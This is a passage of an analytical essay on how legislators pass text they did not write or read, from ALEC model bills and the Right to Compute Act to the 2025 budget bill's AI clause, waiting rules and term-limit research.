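The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below their cut-off were probably copies too. Their count also leaves out bills that borrow a model's idea in new wording and bills copied from models missing from their list. ALEC has claimed that its members introduce more than 1,000 bills a year based on its models, about three times the annual number the reporters found. ALEC may be exaggerating, but legislators may also rewrite many of its models.

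Text matching also flags some bills that did not come from a lobby. Legislators have long reused text from earlier bills that failed, as a Sunlight Foundation developer pointed out in StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills*. Two bills may also take the same definition from federal law. A long law can count as a copy because a few of its pages match a model. Urban Milwaukee's *Outside Groups Co-Wrote 47 State Laws* reports that some of the Wisconsin laws on the list were state budgets that contained only parts of a model. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) uses shared text for a more modest purpose, to measure how similar the policies in two bills are, which does not require knowing who copied whom.

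Establishing influence requires knowing who copied whom, and text matching cannot show that. ALEC's "Stand Your Ground" model, which lets people use force against an attacker instead of retreating, became notorious in 2012 after a neighbourhood watchman killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed teenager, in Florida. Florida had passed its law in 2005, sponsored by two ALEC members and backed by the National Rifle Association, and ALEC turned it into a model a few months later. A program that matched the two texts without checking dates would wrongly count Florida's law as a copy of ALEC's model.

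Sponsors of bills that match model legislation may not know where the wording came from. Mary Kiffmeyer, a Republican senator in Minnesota and a state chair for ALEC, told the Star Tribune that someone had accused her of taking a voter identification bill from ALEC. She denied it and found the charge insulting because she had once run the state's elections. She also said she had sponsored a bill and learned only later that it was a model bill.

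### What the sponsors said

The reporters asked more than 50 sponsors about their bills. Half said they knew the text came from a model bill. Another 20 did not know its source or said they had written at least part of it, and five of those insisted that it was all their own work, although several passages matched a model almost word for word. Nearly all of the sponsors defended copying or had no opinion on it. They were not a random sample, and some legislators did not return calls. Sponsors who knew the source of their text may also have been more willing to talk than those who did not.

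Some sponsors knew little about where their bills came from. Kay Khan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first said that she and a colleague had written her bill to tax sugary drinks. When a reporter pressed her, she spoke to an aide and then said that the American Heart Association had been helping in the background, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Joe Haveman, a Michigan Republican, knew that his bill, which protected a company based outside Michigan from asbestos claims, had come from a lobbyist. He agreed with it because he thought it fair, but said that it "had nothing to do with my passion for anything".

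Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican in Pennsylvania, had his name on 72 copies, more than any other member. He had introduced only one of them, a ban on smoking at work that came from a liberal group. He had co-sponsored the rest based on short memos that did not include the text or name its author. After the reporters sent him the list, he said he would reconsider two of the bills. One called for a convention to amend the US Constitution, and the other was a version of Haveman's bill. Murt said he would never support limiting asbestos victims' right to sue.

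Murt's case comes close to showing how what a legislator signed compares with what he wanted. On asbestos, the drafters' wishes had prevailed over his without his noticing. He disowned only two of the 72 bills, and he may have supported roughly the same thing as the other 70 anyway. But he was judging them from a list and a reporter's questions, so he may not have known what every clause did.

ALEC's main defence is that legislators answer to voters. Meierling said that voters will punish a member at the next election if she fails to represent them. Shana Sally, an ALEC spokeswoman, told Wyloge and colleagues that ALEC publishes its model bills, and that it would be unfair to deny companies a vote on them when state laws affect companies so much. Debbie Lesko, who sponsored 18 ALEC bills in Arizona's legislature before going to Congress, said a member can change a model as she likes, and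 that using one beats "reinventing the wheel".

Companies often know best what a rule would cost them. That is a good reason to hear them, but a weaker reason to let them vote on the text in private while the patients or workers it affects have no vote. Elections are a limited check, because voters can punish a member for copying a bad bill only if they find out, and the copy does not name its author. In Arizona, lobbyists had to report who paid them and how much they spent on legislators, but not which bills they were working on.

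### Liberal models, unions and uniform laws

Liberal groups also write model bills. Joel Rogers, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, founded a group called ALICE in 2012 to give state legislators a library of progressive bills, and it later became part of the State Innovation Exchange. Legislators could not join ALICE as members, and it had far less money than ALEC. In 2019 the exchange's director said it no longer offered model bills, though its library had been online the week before. Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters that progressive groups had failed to match ALEC because they had not invested in relationships with legislators, which ALEC starts building as soon as they are first elected.

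Trade unions also supply text for bills. In 2016 Celeste Plumlee, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored a bill on pay and working conditions. According to an adviser who worked on it, the sick-leave section came from the United Food and Commercial Workers union, the section on disclosing wages from Minnesota, and the section on work schedules from a bill by the US senator Elizabeth Warren. Plumlee thought it made sense to use provisions that others had already worked out. The bill never got a committee hearing.

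Some model bills exist because states need matching laws. One interstate compact, an agreement between states, makes it easier for a doctor licensed in one state to work in others. This is possible only if several legislatures pass much the same text, and a state that rewrites the important parts has not joined. A legislator voting on a compact therefore faces the same take-it-or-leave-it choice as the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's referendum, but she has a good reason to accept the limit.

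The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, drafts laws on subjects where differences between states cause trouble, such as sales and wills. States appoint its members, who are all lawyers. They debate each draft section by section at two or more annual meetings, and the public can read the drafts. The commission's best-known work, written with the American Law Institute, is the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted at least in part. Melissa Hortman, then Speaker of the Minnesota House, spent a week at the commission's 2019 meeting. She thought borrowing good ideas was quite different from passing a bill without knowing who wrote it and what they would gain.

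Even a neutral body can favour the groups that take most interest in its work. In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argued that an industry can sometimes capture such bodies, because most members know little about the subject and rely on the few who do. The commission's advantage is that outsiders can see its drafts and object before a legislature receives them.

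California has a simpler way of disclosing where many bills come from. The legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and the outside group that proposed it is its "sponsor". Groups announce which bills they are sponsoring. Before each bill's hearing, committee staff write an analysis that lists the groups for and against it and normally names the sponsor. Several Minnesota legislators told the Star Tribune that they had not heard of this kind of disclosure and were unsure how it would work in their state.

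The reporters in 2019 needed the equivalent of 150 computers running for months to find out where bills came from, which a Californian legislator can usually learn from a few lines of a committee analysis. Emily Shaw of the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigns for open government, said that people have to search for model bills only because lobbying disclosure rules fail to capture the information. California's practice relies on legislators being frank about where their bills came from, but members can see from it whose claims to check.

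### Models on AI and computing

The 2019 count ends in October 2018, but legislators have continued to copy model bills. Idaho legislators, for example, used a model from the advocacy group Do No Harm for a law against spending public money on transgender care, according to KREM. ALEC has since taken up artificial intelligence, and in March 2026 it released a guide for state legislators with seven model policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

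ALEC describes one of its model policies on AI as a clarification that discrimination is illegal whatever technology a person uses to commit it. In another, ALEC holds that states should not tax AI services differently from other services. The anti-discrimination model mostly restates existing law, so a legislator might see no harm in it. But it could give her something to vote for in place of a bill that puts new duties on the companies that make or use AI systems.

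The Right to Compute Act, which ALEC (2026) features in the guide, would change more. It would let a state restrict the lawful use of computing only if the restriction is "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling" government interest. American courts use these words for their strictest test, which they normally reserve for laws that limit basic rights such as free speech. For ordinary business regulations, they ask only whether the legislature had a reasonable basis. A member who votes for the act because she likes the idea of a right to use computers would also make it much harder for her state to defend a later AI law in court.

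The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) is the first law of this kind. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. Its preamble begins with the same praise for "innovations in computational technology, such as machine learning" as the model on ALEC's website. Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation* reports that ALEC based its model on the Montana bill, though a reader who found the shared wording with a text-matching program might conclude that Montana had copied ALEC. The State Policy Network, an association of conservative think tanks, credits the law to its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, and to Tanner Avery and his colleagues at the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank.

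The text then spread to other states, including New Hampshire, where legislators considered a similar bill, HB 1124. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying arm, openly told them in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill builds on the ALEC model.

At their annual meeting in Orlando in July 2026, ALEC's members considered more model bills, including one to protect data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. The account in Truthout's *Right-Wing Bill Mill Meeting Centers Voter Suppression, Protecting Data Centers*, which comes from a strong critic of ALEC, also lists NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, among the meeting's top sponsors.

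## Voting on bills that were not read

Thomas Murt put his name to 71 model bills based on short memos, and many legislators work in a similar way. Members of Congress vote on thousand-page laws after reading a summary, and it is hard to tell afterwards who read what. The best evidence that legislators vote on text they haven't read comes from those who admit that a clause surprised them. The 2025 US budget law, which President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, produced an unusual number of these admissions.

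### A thousand pages overnight

The act extended the 2017 income tax cuts, raised spending on the military and border control, and cut public health insurance and food aid for poorer Americans. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, which exempts budget bills from the filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority of senators block most other bills. Few large bills pass Congress, so members try to attach unrelated measures to those that will.

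The version of the One Big Beautiful Bill that reached the House floor had 1,037 pages and nearly 200,000 words, according to Reason's *Belated Republican Objections to the One Big Beautiful Bill*. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to pass it before Memorial Day. To win over the last doubtful Republicans, House leaders made concessions in a 42-page amendment released only hours before the final vote, according to Roll Call's *Sweeping budget package passes House after weeks of arm twisting* (2025). The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that the text was finished at 10:40 p.m. on 21 May.

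At 11:50 p.m. the House took up a resolution setting the terms of debate, reprinted in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The resolution would treat the late amendment as adopted and the whole bill as read. It would also waive all points of order, the objections any member can raise to enforce the chamber's rules.

Some members had studied the text. Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited page numbers for clauses he thought were favours to polluters and gun makers. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had noticed that the original bill removed a tax on gun silencers and that the late amendment also ended their regulation. He asked Republicans to name who had wanted the change and offered to give up speaking time for an answer, but nobody gave a name. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, said soon after midnight that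 he had read both the bill and the amendment.

The House passed the bill shortly before 7 a.m. by 215 votes to 214.

### What members said they had missed

A few days later Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told a town hall that he had not known the bill would limit judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders, and that he would have voted against that measure if he had. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then wrote that she had not known about a clause barring states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no.

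Greene blamed the length of the bill and last-minute changes, but neither clause was a last-minute change. A committee had approved the contempt clause three weeks before the vote, and Reason found the AI clause in a report that the House Budget Committee distributed on 20 May. Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, also raised the AI clause in the debate. The rush therefore can't fully explain why Greene and Flood missed these clauses.

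If either Flood or Greene had voted no, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215, but it is hard to be sure that either would have. Flood had reason to plead ignorance, since people in the crowd were booing him when he did so. Greene's fellow Republicans could have persuaded her to vote yes. She later told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that she did not love the bill but had voted for the good things in it.

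At a June hearing, MeriTalk reported, Greene said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. That is a fair summary of the bill, but any summary of a 200,000-word text has to leave out almost everything. This one omitted a clause that mattered a great deal to Greene but little to the bill's promoters.

### The Senate takes one clause out

Senators changed the AI clause to deny certain federal subsidies to states that regulated AI. By then state officials had noticed the clause, and a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against it. Parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove it. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Their compromise would have cut the ban on state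 regulation to five years and exempted laws such as Tennessee's.

*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how this deal collapsed. Blackburn decided its wording still had problems and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole clause. After 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority. The contempt clause was also removed in the Senate.

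Legislators therefore did exercise control over the AI clause, but mostly because outsiders had read it. The governors and parents cared about one subject, and they had almost six weeks between the House and Senate votes to find the clause and object. This is fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators wait for the people affected to complain instead of checking everything themselves, and it works only when somebody notices the problem in time.

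After voting for a tax bill, several Republican senators told reporters that they had not known about its clause on gambling losses. Chuck Grassley, who sits on the Senate Finance Committee, said he did not know how the clause got in, according to Deseret News (2025). Under the old rules, a gambler who won $100,000 and lost $100,000 in a year could deduct all the losses and owe nothing. The new law lets him deduct only 90% of them, so he owes tax on $10,000 that he never made. The committee's chairman had published the clause on 16 June, but CT Mirror (2025) reports that it came to public attention only days before the bill passed, when professional gamblers pointed it out.

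Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, so the House then had to accept or reject the Senate's text as it stood. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, had just called it "morally and fiscally bankrupt", and his colleague Chip Roy had said the House must fix its treatment of energy tax credits. Wake Up To Politics' *Three Big Beautiful Delays* notes that the House made none of the changes they wanted, and that both voted to advance the bill anyway. It passed on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Self and Roy knew what they disliked, but the alternative was to let the 2017 tax cuts expire, and legislators will accept more from whoever writes a proposal when the alternative is bad.

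### Other hurried votes

Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved its own version, but on 12 October House leaders replaced it with a text that negotiators had finished overnight. The House passed the new text the same day. The committee's senior Democrat, John Conyers, later told the filmmaker Michael Moore, "We don't read most of the bills."

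In December 2017 the Senate passed a tax bill of nearly 500 pages at about 2 a.m., a few hours after senators received the text, which had handwritten changes in the margins. Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, complained that lobbyists had a list of the late amendments before she did. The finished law mistakenly made restaurants and shops spread the cost of renovations over 39 years instead of deducting it at once, and Congress did not correct this until March 2020.

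In May 2010, the Greek parliament similarly approved the terms of a rescue loan two days after the government submitted them. Officials from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund had negotiated the terms with the finance ministry, and Greece needed the money to repay bonds due that month. Michalis Chrysochoidis, then the minister in charge of the police, admitted in 2012 that he had not read the agreement, saying that his job had been to fight crime.

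Short bills can also pile up. In February 2026 the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Members working ten hours a day on nothing else would have had less than 11 minutes per bill. They may still have read the bills, since many had been available for days or weeks. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic member, said leaders were hurrying because legislators running for statewide office face limits on fundraising during the session. Some of her colleagues had started using chatbots to summarise bills.

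### How long the reading takes

The budget bill was 200,000 words long at 10:40 p.m. on 21 May 2025. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose, a member would have needed 13 hours and 20 minutes to read it. She had about eight hours, enough for three-fifths of the bill if she neither slept nor listened to the debate. Reading aloud takes longer. When Democrats made the Senate's clerks read out a 940-page version in June, it took almost 16 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate clerks complete marathon reading of 940-page ‘one big, beautiful bill’*. That version included the gambling clause.

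This calculation is a little unfair to the House leaders, because most of the text had been public since at least 20 May. A member who had already read that version had to read only the 42-page amendment, which would have taken about half an hour. A member could have read the rest over the previous two days by dropping nearly everything else.

A member of Congress who read a whole bill would still have trouble understanding it, because much of a federal bill consists of instructions for editing older laws. The tax act of 2017 abolished the penalty for going without health insurance by changing "2.5 percent" to "Zero percent" and "$695" to "$0" in an existing section. Those lines don't mention insurance, so a reader would have had to look up the section to understand the change.

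A member's staff can divide the reading. Ten aides who took 20,000 words each could have read the budget bill in 80 minutes, and one of them would have come across the AI clause. To raise it with his boss, that aide would have had to know his boss would object. If he handled farm policy and saw the clause as a technical matter for the commerce committee, he might not have mentioned it.

### Voting on a colleague's advice

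Legislators used these methods long before bills reached a thousand pages. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed House members in 1969 soon after particular votes. Members first considered whether a bill divided the people whose opinions mattered to them, such as constituents, colleagues, party leaders and interest groups. If it did not, they voted as those people expected and gave the matter little more thought. If it did, they often consulted a colleague, usually one who sat on the relevant committee and broadly shared their politics.

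In *Yeas and Nays* (1975), Donald Matthews and James Stimson used the term "cue-taking" for the way members of Congress follow others when they lack expert knowledge of a bill. They built a computer simulation in which such members took cues from sources such as the president, their party's leaders, the committee chair and colleagues from their own state. It predicted close to nine in ten of the individual votes they tested.

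The simulation's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because two conservatives from Texas would often vote alike even if both read every word of a bill. The simulation also predicts only yes or no votes. A similar one would have correctly predicted Greene's yes vote on the budget bill, but she has said she would not have voted that way had she known what was in it. A simulation can therefore be highly accurate without showing whether members would still have followed their cues if they had known more.

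A member today may also get a memo from her own aide, a summary from the committee and a list of arguments from her party's leaders. All of these take less time to read than the bill, and the last two come from people who want her vote.

### Leaders who know more

James Curry, another political scientist, argued in *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) that this dependence gives party leaders and committee chairs much of their power. Leaders and chairs have large expert staffs and know what is in a bill because they negotiated it. Ordinary members have a few overworked aides, so they rely on their leaders' account of the bill. Curry drew on interviews with members and staff, his own observations on Capitol Hill, and data on House bills.

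Curry found that leaders can increase this advantage by withholding the text, scheduling the vote soon after its release, or writing it in complicated language. The economic stimulus bill of 2009, for example, ran to more than 1,100 pages, and members received the final version about 13 hours before debate was due to start. A member who has no time to find problems has to trust her party or vote against it without a specific reason. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, told Russell Berman of *The Atlantic* in May 2025 that he would probably vote no on the budget bill if he had no time to read it. He voted yes less than 48 hours later, only hours after the final text came out.

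Curry also found that leaders restrict information more on the bills that matter most to the party, and that members then vote with their leaders more often. Leaders would probably have got party-line votes on many of those bills anyway. He tried to allow for this statistically, but we can't observe how members would have voted if they had received the text earlier. His interviews are better evidence of how restricting information works, because members told him they felt uninformed and resented it.

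Secrecy can also help members reach an agreement. Interest groups that see a half-finished compromise may attack the part that hurts them before negotiators add the part that makes up for it. The leaders Curry describes therefore had some reason to negotiate in private, though this does not explain why they needed to vote so soon after finishing.

Members can also have plenty of time to debate a bill and still not change it. *Mercy and Malice*, an inside account of the 2017 attempt to repeal President Obama's health law, describes a House committee hearing that lasted 27 hours. Democrats proposed one amendment after another, and nearly every vote followed party lines. The committee approved the bill with no substantive changes, because Speaker Paul Ryan's inner circle had written it and the majority had already decided to support it.

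### When relying on others makes sense

No member can master health insurance, military procurement and fishing quotas. If each one studies a few subjects and advises the others, the House knows far more than it would if all 435 members spent 13 hours on the same bill. Reading the text is also a poor way for most people to find out what a law will do, and a member will usually learn more from a good summary by an expert who shares her aims. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she gives up real authority over most bills but loses little if her advisers want what she wants.

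In 2025 a spokesman for the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee made a similar argument about its part of the budget bill, telling The Bulwark that many of the policies were long-standing Republican priorities that members had discussed for years. The reporter replied that a third of the committee's Republicans had not been on it a year earlier, and that the hearing the spokesman cited had hardly touched on the cuts in the bill. Members can know their party's general aims without knowing how many people a new rule would remove from an insurance programme.

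Relying on a colleague also assumes that the colleague knows what is in the bill. In November 2025 the Senate passed a bill to end a 43-day government shutdown. It included a clause that let senators sue the government for $500,000 per violation if investigators obtained their phone records without telling them. A prosecutor investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol had obtained the records of eight Republican senators. Tom Cole, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, whom other Republicans would normally ask about a spending bill, told a hearing that he had not known about the clause (Deseret News, 2025). Speaker Johnson learned of it only after the Senate had voted. He told reporters that he trusted John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, according to Axios' *House to overturn Senate's $500k perk for seized phone records* (2025).

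Each member had sensibly relied on someone better placed, but they were all ultimately relying on a few senators who had an interest in the clause. Most of the eight senators did not know about the clause until the text came out. One of them, Dan Sullivan of Alaska, found it when he and his staff read the bill, Fox News reported. His office had only a weekend to read it.

House members discovered the clause before they voted but still passed the bill, 222 to 209, because rejecting it would have kept the government closed. A week later they voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause. The Senate did not take up the repeal, so in January 2026 the House attached it to a package of spending bills that the Senate would find hard to refuse, as described in NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue*.

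Following an adviser's cue works best when the adviser has studied the whole bill, has nothing to gain from any one clause, and can expect to be caught if he is wrong. The member must also be realistically able to vote against the bill. Advice is less useful on a bill that combines tax cuts, border security and AI regulation, because a colleague who agrees with her on two of these may disagree on the third, and she has only one vote on the whole bill.

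### Waiting periods

The usual remedy is to make legislators wait. Under the House's 72-hour rule, members may not take up a bill until its text, or the committee's draft report on it, has been public for 72 hours. The Congressional Research Service report *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) explains how a simple majority can bypass the rule in one day. The House first adopts a resolution that lets it consider further resolutions without the normal delay. It then adopts a second resolution that waives the 72 hours for the bill, and votes on the bill.

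House leaders took this route in May 2025. On 20 May members debated a resolution to lift the delay for any resolution on the budget bill, and the next night they took up such a resolution, which waived all points of order. A member who wanted her 72 hours would have had to raise a point of order, which the majority had just waived. In June 2026 the House lifted the delay again for the next budget bill, by 213 votes to 211 (House Rules Committee, *H. Res. 1336*, 2026).

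The rule has gaps even when leaders follow it. It does not restart the waiting period when the House adopts a resolution that treats an amendment to a bill as already passed, which is how the 42 pages got into the budget bill. Republican leaders had promised in a separate protocol to wait until the third calendar day after publishing a major amendment of this kind, except in the most urgent cases, but members cannot enforce that promise on the floor. The rule also does not apply to bills passed under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and allows no floor amendments. According to the Congressional Research Service, these made up 783 of the 1,106 measures the House acted on in 2021 and 2022, or 71%. Most were uncontroversial and so received little scrutiny.

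Waiting rules do have some effect. Democrats on the Budget Committee were entitled to two calendar days to write their objections to the budget bill, so the Rules Committee could not meet until Wednesday. According to NOTUS, this is why leaders held the hearing at 1 a.m. that day.

California's legislature can't easily waive its waiting period, because voters added it to the state constitution in 2016. Every bill must be in print and online in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote, unless the governor declares an emergency. When legislators reached deals on climate and energy late in their 2025 session, they had to extend the session by a day to comply. This shows that leaders will change their timetable if they have to, but not that members used the extra day to read the bills.

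The clauses that surprised members in 2025 suggest that extra time helps outsiders more than legislators. Greene missed a clause that had been public for two days, Grassley one public for two weeks, and Flood one public for three weeks. But state governors, professional gamblers and reporters each found the clause that concerned them. A longer wait would have given the gamblers time to find allies in the Senate, as the governors did.

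### Requiring members to read

Some reformers want to make members read the bills themselves. The libertarian group DownsizeDC has campaigned for a law requiring members to swear, before voting for a bill, that they had read it or heard it read. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed that the Senate wait one day for every 20 pages of a bill before voting on it, which would have meant a 52-day wait for the 1,037-page budget bill. Congress has adopted neither idea.

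Paul's version would at least give leaders a reason to write shorter bills. But a sworn statement would be easy to sign and almost impossible to check, and it would not show that the member understood the bill. Members who took it seriously would spend hours reading about other people's subjects instead of working on their own. The requirement would also not address cases like those of Self and Roy, who voted for the bill knowing what was wrong with it.

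Congress has sometimes scheduled a second vote on laws it passed in an emergency. The Patriot Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, so members would have to vote again to keep them. In 2006, after months of argument, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. The second debate was better informed, but by then the government relied on the powers, and members who voted against them risked being blamed for any later attack.

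### Why the courts do not check

American federal courts will not strike down a law because legislators had not read it. Under the enrolled-bill rule, which comes from *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892), they will not even check whether both chambers passed the same text if the presiding officers have certified that they did.

The case began when Marshall Field, a Chicago department store company, and other importers asked for refunds of duties they had paid under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the act was void because the copy President Harrison signed was missing a section on tobacco that both chambers had passed, according to the records of Congress. After a bill passes, clerks prepare a final copy, called the enrolled bill, and the Speaker of the House and the president of the Senate sign it. Justice John Harlan wrote for the Supreme Court that judges must accept those signatures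 as conclusive. He thought that questioning them would be disrespectful to Congress, and that nobody could rely on a law if a court might later find a mistake in the records behind it.

Under this rule, a 2006 budget law stood even though the House and Senate had passed different texts. The Senate's version required Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to pay to rent some medical equipment for 13 months. A clerk wrote 36 months in the copy sent to the House, and the House passed that version. President George W. Bush then signed a text that said 13. The difference was worth about $2 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the bill had not become law because the chambers had not passed the same text, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007, relying on *Marshall Field*.

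Harlan's reasons apply more strongly to unread bills. A court could compare two printed texts, but to find out what 535 members knew when they voted, it would have to question them all, and anyone who disliked a law could demand that it do so. Judges therefore protect Congress's formal authority and leave concerns about its real authority to members and voters.

Some state courts are less deferential. Colorado's constitution requires clerks to read a bill aloud in full if a member insists. In 2019, Republican state senators trying to slow the majority down demanded a reading of a bill of about 2,000 pages. Senate staff set several computers to read different parts at once, each at roughly 650 words a minute. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2021 that unintelligible sounds did not count as a reading, but left the senate to decide how to do it properly.

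## Evidence on whether legislators control what they did not write

Political scientists have tried to find out what legislators knew about a bill, a question judges do not ask. The most obvious evidence, how often bills pass without amendment, is of little use for this.

### Why an easy vote proves little

Suppose most legislators want to spend 50 on a programme, and the official who drafts the bill would like to spend 80. If he expects them to notice and punish him, he proposes 50. If he expects nobody to read the bill, he proposes 80. Either bill passes without amendment, so the voting record looks the same. The two cases can be told apart only when something changes, such as the amount legislators want to spend.

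| What changes | If the drafter fears the legislators | If nobody checks the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators now want 30 | he proposes 30 | he still proposes 80 |
| A new drafter would like 60 | he still proposes 50 | he proposes 60 |
| Legislators learn what the bill does | they pass it anyway | they cut it or reject it |

*A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion* (Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast 1989) presents a formal model in which, in its simplest form, only officials act, yet policy depends entirely on what elected politicians want. This possibility also makes it hard to settle whether Japan's ministries or its ruling party govern. Scholars have tended to assume an answer. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that expects experts to use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and another that points to how much oversight legislators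 carry out and assumes it is enough.

Weingast had earlier looked for a telling change at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In the 1970s the FTC took on oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and television advertising aimed at children, and by 1979 many people regarded it as out of control. Critics of such agencies noted that Congress rarely held hearings on them, barely examined their budgets and often knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that the same would be true of an agency that feared Congress, because Congress would seldom need to punish it.

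Weingast and Moran compared the FTC's cases with the views of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it, as rated by the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new law on the cost of credit, and a smaller share under an old law that protected small businesses, when the subcommittee was more liberal. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26 out of 100, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC had done what the old subcommittee wanted and that the new one punished it for doing so.

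Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman in 1977, was a former chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. He had written much of the consumer legislation that the agency applied.

*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran 1983), the full version of the study, is suggestive, but its figures on cases stop in 1976, before the subcommittee turned against the agency. The evidence for later years is the clash of 1979, when the FTC had failed to adjust to its new overseers and Congress had to intervene. Weingast and Moran attribute that failure to cases already under way, and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. The political scientist Terry Moe objected in 1987 that such studies show how Congress might control an agency without showing that it does, and that other institutions influence agencies too. The consumer movement of the 1960s could also have moved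 the senators and the FTC in the same direction without either following the other.

Even if Weingast and Moran are right, they found control by a subcommittee. They warned that committees may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole, so their result gives little reason to think that senators outside the subcommittee had control.

### When legislators lose their experience

Term limits offer a different test, because they reduce what legislators know without much changing the kinds of people elected. In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long state legislators could serve, usually to between six and twelve years. Courts or legislators later removed the limits in six states. In the other 15, the limits forced out many experienced members, and in 1998 newcomers made up 60% of Michigan's lower house. The limits did not apply to civil servants, legislative staff or lobbyists.

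*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Term limits had almost no effect on the backgrounds or ideology of the people voters elected, but they increased the power of governors and state agencies over legislation and weakened majority leaders and committee chairs. Since the newcomers had much the same politics as other legislators, their inexperience is a more likely explanation for this shift in power than a change in what legislators wanted.

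Budgets are better evidence of who holds power than surveys of what people think, because the governor typically proposes a budget and the legislature then changes it. *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2006) describes an in-depth study of four states, which found that legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets once term limits took effect. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) quotes Thad Kousser and John Straayer's conclusion from the budget records that term limits had caused "a significant erosion of legislative independence".

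The new members probably deferred to the governor or did not see what to change. An unamended budget, like an unamended bill, could also mean that the governor had anticipated what legislators wanted. But that would explain the change only if governors had started writing budgets more to legislators' taste just when legislators became less able to resist them.

Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms*, surveyed the heads of state agencies and found that term limits did not change how often they dealt with legislators overall, but that legislators in states with limits asked them for information significantly less often. A new member may not know to ask about an agency's backlog or an awkward court ruling it has to deal with, which an experienced member may already know about.

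There is less evidence about staff. Niemi and Rulison report that legislatures tended to hire more experienced staff after term limits took effect. California's bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied more on their staff to write them, although critics had expected amateur legislators to write simple, narrow bills. This change does not show whose preferences the bills reflected. In an earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell thought power was moving towards governors and "possibly" towards legislative staff.

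Opponents of term limits had also warned that lobbyists would take over, and researchers disagree about whether they did. The study that Pew Charitable Trusts described found that legislators ceded power to both governors and lobbyists. Niemi and Rulison think the effects partly cancel out. New members need lobbyists' information more than their predecessors did, but they are more suspicious of lobbyists, who have also lost the friends they had made among the veterans. *Assessing the Term Limits Experiment*, a paper from the Cato Institute, which favoured the limits, claims that they did not strengthen interest groups, but it predates the published results of the 2002 survey. Kousser (2025), in *Legislatures Under Stress*, appears to conclude that lobbyists' influence stayed stable while the balance of power with the executive changed.

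Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits passed different or worse policies. This may mean that governors and staff mostly wanted what the veteran legislators who left had wanted. Or the comparisons may have been too coarse, since researchers who compare whole programmes would not notice a change in how a bill defines a small business.

States did not adopt term limits at random. Nearly all of those that adopted them did so by ballot initiative, and voters who distrust legislators may also elect governors who like to dominate them. Term limits also affect legislators' effort as well as their experience. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, a study of more than 780,000 bills from states with term limits, reports that members who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes. Some of the deference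 to governors may therefore come from reduced effort rather than inexperience.

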